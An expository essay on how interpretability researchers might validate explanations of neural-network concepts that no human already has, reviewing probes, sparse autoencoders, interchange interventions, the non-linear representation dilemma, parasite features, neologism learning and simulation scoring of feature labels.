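# How to validate an explanation of a concept that no human already has

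## What a concept no human holds is, and what there is to validate

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network and why the network gives the outputs it does. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, often billions. Its designers choose the form of the calculation and the training examples, and the training procedure sets the numbers. Nobody specifies the categories that the finished network uses to sort its inputs, so researchers have to find them afterwards. Much of explaining a network is identifying these categories, or concepts.

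A concept, here, is a way of sorting or measuring cases that a mind or a model can apply to new ones. Researchers usually check a claim to have found one by having a person look at what the network responds to and recognise it as, for example, dogs, sarcasm or the colour red. That check is impossible when no person has the concept. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move, the 37th of the game, that commentators found very strange and that changed the course of the game. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that AlphaGo had picked up some general pattern in the position that people had not thought of and still do not understand. Go players could not confirm an explanation of that pattern by recognising it, so the explanation would have to be validated in some other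 way.

### Activations, directions and features

A network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, typically hundreds or thousands of them, called the activation at that layer. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Researchers first looked for concepts in the single numbers (the "neurons"), but many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, mentions neurons that respond to both cats and cars. Researchers therefore turned to directions in the space. A concept vector is a direction that researchers take to stand for a concept. The further an activation lies along it, the more strongly they take the concept to be present in the input.

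One way to find such a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a property in the activations. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and colleagues developed a well-known related method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). A researcher runs pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network, then fits a flat boundary between the two groups of activations. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to that boundary. The researcher can then test whether a small step in the striped direction changes the network's "zebra" output.

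Sparse autoencoders need no labels. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and rewrites each activation h as a weighted sum of a few of them:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

with most of the weights z equal to zero. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights, which pushes the autoencoder to use few directions at a time. Each direction on the list is a "feature". Nothing in the procedure says what a feature means, and this is where recognition comes in. Someone looks at the inputs on which the feature has its largest weights and names what they share.

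Nobody can do this by hand for a whole autoencoder, which typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features according to *DECODE* (2026), so language models do most of the naming. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a scoring method in which a language model drafts a description of a feature from examples, then predicts which new texts will activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) relays a warning that such descriptions are only hypotheses about what the features stand for.

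Some features are hard to name. *DECODE* describes two that each activate on an arbitrary-looking subset of mathematical terms, with no distinction that anyone can make out. Such a feature may be an artefact of the autoencoder that the network doesn't use, or it may mark a real distinction that people don't make. People can't tell which by looking at the examples, because in both cases they see nothing in common.

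It can also be too generous. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) examines network dissection, which compares the image regions that excite a unit with regions that people have labelled. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. A unit was credited with a concept at a score of 4%, and the best units shown reached only about 30%.

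### Human concepts, machine concepts and the gap between them

In a 2022 conference keynote, reported in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Kim drew the standard picture of the problem as two overlapping circles, H for what humans have a representation of and M for what machines have a representation of. Kim places move 37 in M minus H, the part that only machines have. In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), Kim explained the gap with the Korean word *jeong*, an attachment somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and only grows with time. An outsider has to learn a good deal about Korean culture to grasp it, and Kim pointed out that humans and machines share far less than two human cultures do.

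Hewitt and colleagues doubt that human and machine concepts fully match even where they seem to overlap. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single number inside a network that tracked the positive or negative tone of a text reasonably well. It probably differs from the human notion of sentiment in systematic ways, but the name encourages people to assume that the two always agree. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for machine concepts, which they do by training a new word into a language model's vocabulary. They reject the objection that larger models will converge on human concepts by themselves, because a machine with superhuman skill will have more concepts that people lack, which should widen the gap.

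They also answer the objection that people already have all the words they need. They concede that a cumbersome description in ordinary language may be possible for any machine concept, but reply that nobody could communicate well if they had to spell out what a house is every time they mentioned one. This is a good argument for new words, but it gives no reason to think that any machine concept is beyond human understanding.

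There is evidence that M minus H is not empty. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so which concepts count changes over time ("smartphone" would not have counted a century ago). He suggests that a network telling sweaters from shoes might use the shape that defines the object, other cues people use (such as shoelaces), reliable cues people do not use (such as a texture typical of sweaters), or accidents of the dataset (such as the background). Engineers routinely reuse parts of a trained network for a new task with good results, so networks cannot be learning accidents alone. TCAV gives evidence that some of what they learn is human, for instance that an image classifier relies on colours like red to identify fire engines. Adversarial examples, such as a picture of a panda that a classifier calls a gibbon after someone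 adds noise too faint to see, show that networks also rely on things people do not. Freiesleben cites a 2019 finding by Ilyas and colleagues that some of these things are patterns that also predict the right answer on new images.

Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and he speculates that useful concepts people do not use outnumber the ones they do. The evidence, mostly from image classifiers, shows that people do not *use* certain patterns, but he leaves open whether they could. For example, a person could perhaps learn to spot sweater texture under a magnifying glass.

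It pays, then, to divide M minus H into three parts.

Some machine concepts merely lack a word. People could assemble them at once from concepts they have. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, mention the property of a text whose first and fifteenth words both contain the letter *a*. No language has a word for that and everybody understands it. (These concepts fall outside H only if H is limited to concepts that somebody already uses. In the 2023 talk Kim drew the circle wider, around everything that existing vocabulary can describe, and that would take them in.)

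People could learn other concepts with effort, though no one has yet, and no short description in existing terms would convey them. Some chess grandmasters seem to have learned patterns from the program AlphaZero in this way.

The remaining part would be concepts that no human could learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the term alien concepts for those that matter to the model's computation but that no one can translate into human terms. Nobody has shown that alien concepts exist, and explanatory optimism is the conjecture that there are few or none that matter.

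Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that if a network's possible internal states form an infinite set, most ways of dividing them into two groups have no finite description. The divisions are uncountable, while finite descriptions are only countable. They acknowledge that most of these possible divisions play no part in anything a network does. Real networks also store their numbers at finite precision, so a network's own code and weights amount to a finite description of every machine concept in it. But there may be no description short enough for a person to take in.

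In practice, it is hard to tell a concept that no one has learned yet from an alien one, which humans cannot learn. If a hundred experts fail to learn a concept, the lessons may be the problem. A test that worked only for learnable concepts would leave alien ones unexamined, and nobody would know in advance which kind they were testing.

### What a validation might certify

"This explanation is right" can mean at least three things: that the model uses the concept, that a given description of the concept is correct, or that the concept corresponds to something in the world beyond the model and its training data.

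A probe may read a property off the activations with high accuracy even though the later layers don't use it, which is why Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, separate "the property is encoded" from "the model uses the property". Freiesleben likewise holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active when the concept applies and removing or altering it changes the role the concept plays in the network's predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, add that it must be possible to make the model get the property wrong by inserting the activation pattern where it does not belong.

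A description of a concept can be wrong even when the model certainly uses the concept. Freiesleben notes that if basketballs are the only orange objects in a researcher's examples, the vector labelled "basketball" may instead stand for orange. Räz gives the example of a network that responds to part of a photograph where people see a plane. The network might be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. The two descriptions pick out the same things in nearly every photograph of an airfield, but not in other photographs.

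One imaginary network that sorts photographs into wolves and huskies can show that each claim may be true on its own. Freiesleben recounts that networks may rely on the snow in the background for this task.

| What the direction responds to | The researcher's description | Does the model use it? | Is the description correct? | Does it track the world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quirks of a few training photographs that the network memorised | "Long muzzle" | Yes, removing it changes the answers | No | No |
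| A residue of the random numbers from which training began | The exact formula for that residue | No, later layers never read it | Yes | No |
| Snow | "Wolf", because most wolves in the sample stood in snow | No, this network goes by other cues | No | Yes |

Which claim matters depends on what the explanation is for. A safety auditor who wants to know why a model refuses a request needs the model to use the concept and the description of it to be correct, but can accept a concept that corresponds to nothing outside the model. A doctor hoping to learn a new sign of disease needs the concept to track the disease, and cares much less whether this network relies on it.

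With a familiar concept, people rarely notice the difference between the three claims, because recognising the concept settles two of them. Someone who recognises snow already has a description of it and knows that it exists, so only the question of use is left. For a concept humans lack, each claim needs its own evidence.

### Where human familiarity gets into a test

A test that looks independent of what people already know may still depend on it. This can happen in four places, the earliest being the choice of candidates. Freiesleben observes that TCAV cannot find concepts people lack, because a person has to supply examples of the concept. Network dissection chooses from a fixed list of labels. Räz compares this to the "bad lot" problem in the philosophy of science, where the best hypothesis on a list may still be false if the true one was never on it. Pierucci and colleagues think the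 inside of networks has looked so familiar so far because researchers have mostly used tools built to find familiar concepts. Sparse autoencoders do better here. They assume, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, that concepts lie along straight directions and that few are active at once, but these assumptions are about the form of a concept and would suit an unfamiliar one as well as a familiar one.

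The language of a description can also make us miss a concept. Most methods ask for one sentence of English, so a concept that takes forty pages to state will look like no concept. Odd wording can also make a useful description look wrong. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt reports that a small model trained on very terse answers offered "lack" as a synonym for their style. The team thought this was a failure until they asked the model for "a lack answer" and got a terse one.

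*C²R* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, had one language model describe each feature from 15 samples and another, the judge, predict whether the feature would activate on 15 unseen ones. A strength of this test is that the network itself determines the right answers. But the evidence that the judge was reliable was its 97.3% agreement with human annotators. A judge that could apply a concept people cannot would have agreed with them less often, and so would have seemed less reliable.

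A preference for familiar concepts can also be built into the standard of success, in which case a better judge will not remove it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) defines interpretability, for image models, as agreement between features and concepts that human annotators have marked. This is a sensible measure for someone who wants familiar features, but a feature that matched none of the marked concepts would get no credit, however much the network relied on it.

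## Testing a concept by intervening on the model

Researchers can directly measure how much a network relies on something by stopping the calculation partway, overwriting some of the numbers and letting the rest run. If the output changes exactly as an explanation predicts, the explanation has passed a test that doesn't require anyone to recognise the concept.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) starts from the view that explaining something means finding what makes a difference to it. A good explanation lets people work out what would have happened if things had been different, and gives them some control over what it explains. On this view, an explanation doesn't have to be familiar, though familiarity may make it easier to use.

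Neural networks suit this approach unusually well. Neuroscientists can record from and disturb only a small part of a brain, but anyone with a copy of a network can read and overwrite every number in it. A program can also score an explanation without a human judge, by comparing the output predicted from the explanation with the network's actual output. The same procedure can test a one-word explanation such as "snow" or one that takes forty pages of code.

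### Removing, amplifying and swapping

The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces part of an activation with zero, its average value or its value on a reference input. If the behaviour then fails, the part was necessary. Barez and colleagues recommend ablating random parts of the same size as a comparison, since any damage might do some harm. They also describe the reverse test, which replaces everything except the chosen part and checks whether the behaviour survives. The parts researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour typically explain 60–80% of its variation.

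Ablation can show that a striking feature matters less than it seems. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, gave the small language model GPT-2 sentences of the form "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Munigety found fifteen sparse-autoencoder features that each responded strongly to one name, and removed all fifteen at once. The model still favored the right name on 98% of the sentences. The features that looked most selective also tended to have the least effect on the output. But other parts of a network can often make up for a removed part, so a small drop in performance after ablation doesn't prove that the part is normally unused.

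Amplification, which researchers usually call steering, adds a multiple of a concept vector to the activation. This shows that the direction can change the output. But a large multiple may put the network into states it never reaches on its own, and its behavior there may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

Neither method does much to identify which concept a direction stands for, since removing "snow" would spoil the same answers as removing "white ground". Interchange interventions are a stricter test. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, the base and the source, copies part of the internal state from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run finish. An explanation that names an intermediate variable predicts the result for every such pair.

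### The hierarchical equality task

The standard illustration is a puzzle about sameness that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is four items, a, b, c and d. The right answer is "yes" if a = b and c = d are both true or both false.

Suppose the explanation is that the network first computes whether the first pair is equal, then whether the second pair is, and finally compares the two results. A test could use A, A, B, C as the base and A, B, C, C as the source, and copy from source to base only the part of the state that supposedly holds "first pair equal".

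| Run | First pair equal? | Second pair equal? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A, A, B, C | Yes | No | No |
| Source: A, B, C, C | No | Yes | No |
| Base with the source's "first pair equal" | No | No | Yes (predicted) |

The network normally answers "no" to both inputs, so a "yes" after the copying can't just be the source's answer copied over. If the copied numbers encoded something else, such as the identity of the first item, there would be no reason to expect a "yes".

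Researchers repeat this over many pairs. The interchange-intervention accuracy, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines it, is the proportion of pairs for which the swap gives the output that the explanation predicts:

accuracy = (swaps with the predicted output) ÷ (swaps tried)

Guessing would score about 50% on a yes-or-no task with balanced answers. An explanation that scores 100% on every possible swap is a causal abstraction of the network, which roughly means that intervening on the explanation always gives the same result as the matching intervention on the network.

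The researcher also has to know which numbers to swap. Geiger and colleagues give a hand-built network where this is easy. Two of its internal numbers are max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a), which are both zero when a and b are equal and differ otherwise. The variable "first pair equal" therefore corresponds to whether these two numbers match. A rule that translates internal states into the variables of an explanation is called an alignment map.

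In trained networks, single neurons seldom represent single variables. Geiger and colleagues report that an earlier study of a network trained on the equality task found no group of neurons that represented "first pair equal". Rotating the space of activations, so that the axes pointed in new directions, was enough to reveal the variable. The method, distributed alignment search, keeps the network fixed and adjusts the rotation until swaps along certain axes give the predicted outputs. The researcher then measures accuracy on pairs not used in the search.

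Any property that a program can compute could take the place of equality, including one that no person would ever think of, but somebody has to write the program first. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) observes that causal studies typically require a full specification of the high-level explanation before they begin. We don't have that specification for a concept that humans lack.

### Getting a description from the model and testing it

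One way to get a candidate explanation is to ask the model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) put into practice the earlier proposal to coin words for machine concepts. They added one new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google language model, and trained only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model. In each of the 2,100 training examples, a question ended with a request for the kind of answer named by the new word, and the reply had a given property, such as being a single sentence.

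They then asked the model what the word meant, a method called self-verbalization. They either requested synonyms or used a twelve-part questionnaire that a larger model, Gemini, condensed into one instruction. Because the model could have invented its answers, Hewitt and colleagues tested them by plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word with the description and measured whether the replies changed in the same way. In the table, 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% is the strength of the property in the training examples.

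| Property of the replies | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven properties tested | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the long descriptions did nearly as well as the trained words, although the model had never seen a description of what it was learning. Single synonyms did much worse, but "lack", the odd synonym for a terse style mentioned earlier, had a large effect. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had not been through the training, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt adds that explicitly asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same clipped tone,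 so "lack" describes the learned style better than the English phrase the team had in mind.

Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. "Lack" works as a description for two models and tells a person almost nothing, so a description can pass a causal test without being any use to a human reader. (Both models come from Google, so this may be a habit of one family.)

Some of the other odd synonyms look like remnants of the embedding that training started from. The word for short replies started from "accurate", and the model gave "exact", "precise" and "accurate" as its synonyms. The word for frequent "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". However, asking for a "precise" answer did close 48% of the gap for short replies.

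The 127% for wrong replies shows another weakness of plug-in evaluation. The description behind it told the model to be confused or unhelpful and to answer with a random word or a string of characters. Such replies are wrong, but the examples had taught the model to give incorrect answers rather than gibberish. Plug-in evaluation shows that a description produces the measured effect, and two different descriptions may both produce it.

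Nearly all the trained properties were ones people already understand, so the team could tell good descriptions from bad. The exception was a word for replies that a stronger Gemini model finds more probable than a reference reply. People have no obvious way to see this property in a text, but a computer can calculate it. With the trained word in its prompt, the model produced such replies 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it saw a few examples instead. So the causal part of the method also works for a property that nobody can check by eye. However, this experiment tested the word and not a description of it. Hewitt says that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

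### Alignment maps that match anything

The main objection to causal tests concerns the alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, point out that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, or simple in any way. They prove that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy.

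The theorem requires the possible inputs to be countable, as finite texts are. It also requires that no layer lose information about the input, that every output be reachable from some activation at each layer, and that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are reasonable for real networks, though they acknowledge exceptions.

The theorem holds because a complicated enough map can calculate any variable from an activation that has lost no information about the input. Each output also has some activation that produces it, so the map can turn the swapped variables back into an activation that produces the algorithm's answer. The map can therefore implement the algorithm even if the network does not.

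Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit where this happens. It solves the equality task by computing the final answer, q, from all four items in one step. It also computes p, whether the first pair is equal, but p has no effect on the output, which copies q. Someone might still claim that the circuit uses the two-step method. Their map takes p to mean "first pair equal" and "p and q have the same value" to mean "second pair equal", which always gives the correct truth value. On the base input A, A, B, C, p is yes and q is no. The swap changes p to no. To keep "second pair equal" at no, the map must make q differ from p, so it sets q to yes, and the output changes to yes, as the explanation predicted. The claim passes this swap and every other one, even though the output never depended on p.

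Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used a flexible, reversible neural network as the map and tried it on a small network that still had its random starting numbers and had not been trained on the equality task. The two-step explanation scored over 80%. They then tested Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million adjustable numbers, on a task like Munigety's, in which the model must name the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm scored 100% on models with random numbers, which can't do the task. The sentences used for scoring were not used to train the map.

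Researchers who allow only linear maps (such as rotations) may miss concepts that a network stores in some other form, but if they allow every map, passing the test means nothing. One study of small networks that repeat sequences of symbols found variables that no linear map can isolate, though Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet found such a variable in a pretrained large language model. The choice is especially hard for a concept humans lack, because nobody knows beforehand what form the concept should take.

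Plug-in evaluation avoids this objection because it changes only the model's input text and needs no alignment map. But it has the weakness that the gibberish answers showed.

### Generalisation as the missing constraint

In response to this objection, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network does, in a minimal sense, implement every algorithm that some map matches to it. The map gives a researcher control over the network, as the interventionist view requires. But they deny that every true statement of this kind explains something. People usually want to know what a system will do with inputs they haven't tried, or after more training, rather than understand one fixed list of inputs and outputs. A map that is foreign to how the network works won't help them predict that.

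Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who solves the equality puzzle with shapes and faces. If the child does this by comparing two judgements of sameness, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or too broad. A similar test seems to work for language models. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which causal variables found with linear maps helped to predict how models would behave on variants of a task. For example, if the task is to check whether a price lies between two numbers, a variant may give the price in Turkish lira.

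Experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this reply. The flexible maps failed when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences, because the maps had fitted particular names. Sutter and colleagues say that their theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and that generalisation should play a crucial role in analyses of this kind.

The reply is right that matching the swaps isn't enough and that generalisation rules out the most absurd matches. But the interchange test still doesn't work by itself, because validating an explanation now depends mostly on prediction.

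Researchers must also decide which new cases are a fair test. Arrows are a fair test of "same" because people can see that sameness applies to arrows. With an unfamiliar concept, a failure on new inputs might mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that the concept doesn't apply to those inputs. In the experiment with names, the flexible maps passed on new sentences but failed on new names, so the result depended on what the researchers varied.

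### False matches from simple maps

Many researchers have responded by using only linear maps. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* does so explicitly, on the grounds that a successful match is weaker evidence when the map is non-linear. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to Sutter's earlier work, makes this approach look less safe by showing that even linear maps can find variables that a network doesn't use.

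Researchers trained a map to follow an absurd grammar rule in which masculine subjects take a singular verb ("the man next to the counter is") and feminine subjects take a plural one ("the woman next to the counter are"). No competent language model follows this rule. But a model's activations contain one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that pushes the verb towards singular or plural. A linear map can link the two directions, so that swapping the subject's gender moves the activation along the verb direction. The map they trained was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two dimensions. In a billion-parameter Pythia model, the swaps strongly affected the verb, including in sentences not used to train the map.

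Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. Their other main example is a variable that researchers had taken seriously. A benchmark for interpretability methods proposes that language models, like people, may carry a one when they add 27 and 64. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, rotations alone had failed to find a "carry the one" variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one. A successful swap makes the model answer 81 instead of 91, as if there had been nothing to carry. But when the team removed the two dimensions, the model's accuracy on such sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The same signal could also shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which has nothing to do with carrying. Llama may well represent whether there is something to carry, but it probably doesn't use these dimensions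 to add.

Testing for generalisation may not reveal a parasite feature. Both directions in the grammar example are real, and each presumably works for nouns that weren't used to train the map. Predicting what the model writes without a swap would reveal the problem at once, because the model doesn't normally write "the woman are". This test wouldn't help with the sums, because the model already gets them right, and only ablation raised the suspicion of a parasite feature there.

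The team found another sign in the layout of the activations when they moved activations around the two dimensions and recorded what the model did at each point. For real subject-verb number agreement, the activations for each sentence already lay in the region that produces a verb matching its subject, singular or plural. In the parasitic cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output.

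Anyone who knows English can reject the grammar example, because a subject's gender doesn't affect the verb. For a concept humans lack, nobody has that kind of background knowledge, so checks that don't require it matter more, such as ablation and examining the layout of the activations.

Parasite features extend a warning from 2024, when Makelov and colleagues described a "subspace illusion" involving two directions. One separates the inputs but has no path to the output. The other is dormant in normal use but changes the output if activated. Swapping activations along a direction between the two looks like control of a real variable. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable may also lie partly in directions that later layers don't read, so an intervention that uses them isn't automatically an illusion. The reply seems fair, but it helps less with parasite features, where later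 layers may read both directions and the fault is that the network doesn't connect them.

Several explanations may also pass. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that many algorithms can match the same network. Some of these explanations are compatible. For example, "The network checks the first pair and then does the rest in one step" is only a coarser version of the two-step account of the equality task, so both can be true. Others conflict, and the swaps can't show which is right. With familiar concepts, people tend to choose the explanation that sounds natural, which again relies on what they already know. For an unfamiliar concept, they would have to use another criterion, such as which explanation is shorter or predicts more.

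*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) tries to make the causal test stricter. It notes that agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network each variable is, and requires every concept to have its own separate block of numbers. The circuit with p and q would fail this requirement as it stands, because "second pair equal" uses both numbers. But a map that first recombines the numbers can get around the requirement, so the choice of map still matters.

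*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares over thirty ways of scoring an explanation. It uses ten simulated systems whose correct explanations are undisputed, and alters either the system or the explanation so that the two no longer match. Only the causal scores reliably detected the mismatch, and only if they also intervened on the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. An explanation that mentions only three variables implies that the others don't matter, and interchange-intervention accuracy doesn't test this. It also measures only the final output, so an explanation can get a perfect score and still be wrong about the intermediate steps.

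Méloux and colleagues propose a new score that checks the omitted parts. It distinguished valid explanations from broken ones in all ten systems, sometimes after as few as 30 interventions. This is good evidence that causal tests can work where observation alone fails. But the team wrote each alignment map by hand, knowing the right explanation. Someone studying a concept humans lack would have to search for the map and the explanation together, and the false matches turned up in searches of that kind.

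## Testing an explanation by what it predicts

Geiger, Harding and Icard defended causal tests by appealing to prediction, which can also be a test by itself. A tester gives someone only the explanation, shows them new inputs, and counts how often they correctly predict the concept's value or the model's behaviour. If they do well, the explanation contains the right information, even if it looks odd.

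This suits unfamiliar concepts because a computer can supply the right answers. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, give a formal version. Let x be an input to the model and y its output. The concept is a function f that assigns a value to each case:

c = f(x, y)

The learner sees x, and perhaps y, and guesses ĉ. The evaluator compares ĉ with c over many new cases. For a chess concept, the learner would judge whether it applies to each new position. The concept may be as ordinary as "the model refuses to answer" or as unfamiliar as "neuron 1383 fires", and nobody needs to have a word for it.

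The comparison has to account for rare concepts. If a concept applies to 1% of inputs, someone who always answers "no" is right 99% of the time. Researchers therefore often use a correlation, or balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on cases where the concept applies with the success rate on cases where it doesn't. Always answering "no" gives a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

When nobody can compute c, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring practical results, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up. Such results are weaker evidence for any particular explanation, because players improve for many reasons.

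What a test shows also depends on whether the learner predicts the model's output or its internal state. Predicting outputs, usually called simulatability, tests whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do. They can succeed without knowing how the model works, just as someone can predict that a calculator will show 91 for 27 + 64 without knowing how it adds. Predicting activations tests whether a description fits a particular feature, but later layers might ignore that feature even if the predictions are perfect. Neither kind of prediction shows that the model uses the concept, so an intervention is still needed to test that.

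### Simulation scoring

The best-known test of this kind comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to label the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the procedure, which has four steps:

1. A program records the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word) in a set of texts. It sets negative values to zero and converts the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
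2. GPT-4 reads texts with these numbers attached and writes a short label for the neuron.
3. GPT-4 then receives only the label and predicts the number for every token in new excerpts. Usually five of these are excerpts that activate the neuron most and five are random.
4. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

If a is a token's real activation, p is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages over all the tokens, then

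score = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) ÷ √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

A perfect label with a perfect predictor scores 1, and a useless label should score about 0.

OpenAI reported in a summary of the work that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, while the vast majority scored poorly. It said that a neuron might respond to several unrelated things, or to a single concept that people don't understand or have words for. A low score doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. OpenAI also acknowledged that even a high-scoring label only describes a correlation and might fail on unusual texts.

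Cheaper versions give the predictor an easier task. In detection, it judges only whether a text activates the feature, as in the scoring methods described earlier. In fuzzing, a language model sees a text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that its pipeline could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features for about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

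### Labels that name a correlate

Suppose a unit in an image classifier responds to snow, but someone has labelled it "wolf". For simplicity, the unit is either on or off. The first row of the table is for an ordinary collection of 1,000 photographs, in which most wolves stand in snow. The second row is for a collection that separates wolves from snow.

| Collection | Wolf and snow | Wolf, no snow | Snow, no wolf | Neither | Label correct | Correlation |
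|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95 | 5 | 5 | 895 | 99% | 0.94 |
| Balanced | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% | 0 |

The wrong label is useless for predicting the unit on the balanced photographs, even though it does very well on the ordinary ones. A small test is even less likely to reveal the error. With five photographs that turn the unit on and five random ones, "wolf" would get a perfect score nearly three-quarters of the time.

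*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example in which the label is too broad. A neuron activates only on "2000", but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". Only a text containing "2001" can reveal the mistake. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", five random texts will include one about 0.5% of the time.

They then tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each label, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The neurons activated on only 64% of the test items that their labels covered. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" failed to activate on one instance of "Thursday". They also searched a large body of text for whatever activated each neuron, and the labels covered only half of what they found. Among these neurons,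 labels with higher original scores did not do better (the correlation was −0.1), though this may be partly because all the scores were high to begin with. In interchange interventions, the neurons picked out by their labels had about as much effect on most tasks as randomly chosen ones.

Part of this stricter test would work for a concept humans lack. A computer can calculate the concept's value for any input, so it can search for cases where the prediction and the activation disagree. But it can't find cases that the data don't contain. If snow and wolves always appeared together, someone would have to make new pictures with only one of them.

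*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a neuron's label by having an image generator draw pictures from it and checking whether they activate the neuron. For one neuron, pictures of "small round beards" had an activation rate of 0.26, and pictures of a "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98. This is a good way to separate a concept from its correlates, but the generator has to be able to draw what the label describes. It learned from pictures with human captions, so it would probably draw an unfamiliar concept badly.

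### High scores without an explanation

Prediction scores have fared badly in 2026. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked at fuzzing tests for 500 features on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features and their labels. Most of the excerpts that activated a feature had the strongest activation exactly in the middle, because the software had cut them that way. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that read the labels managed 0.838. (Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software.)

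OpenAI's simulation data have a different flaw. Each file lists the five excerpts with the strongest activations first. On a sample of 400 neurons, a rule that predicted activity on those five excerpts scored 0.227 on average, higher than GPT-4's 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see the order, so it couldn't have used this rule. But its score looks less impressive when a rule that uses no information about the particular neuron can beat it.

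Chen also built a cleaner test from excerpts cut at random places. A commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among the features, so the labels carry information. Chen did not show that the flaws change which features score best.

The random choice of examples may be a bigger problem. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the source of the texts, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. Together these choices affected the scores more than the type of sparse autoencoder did, although researchers often use the scores to compare autoencoders. In simulation scoring, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten highest-scoring on another. Rewording the labels made little difference, which suggests that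 the predictor responds to their meaning.

The average score across a large set of features was fairly stable, so these tests may still be useful for comparing whole methods if everyone uses the same procedure. They are much less useful for judging a single feature. This is a serious limitation here because someone who thinks they have found a concept humans lack usually has one feature in mind and can't check its label by eye.

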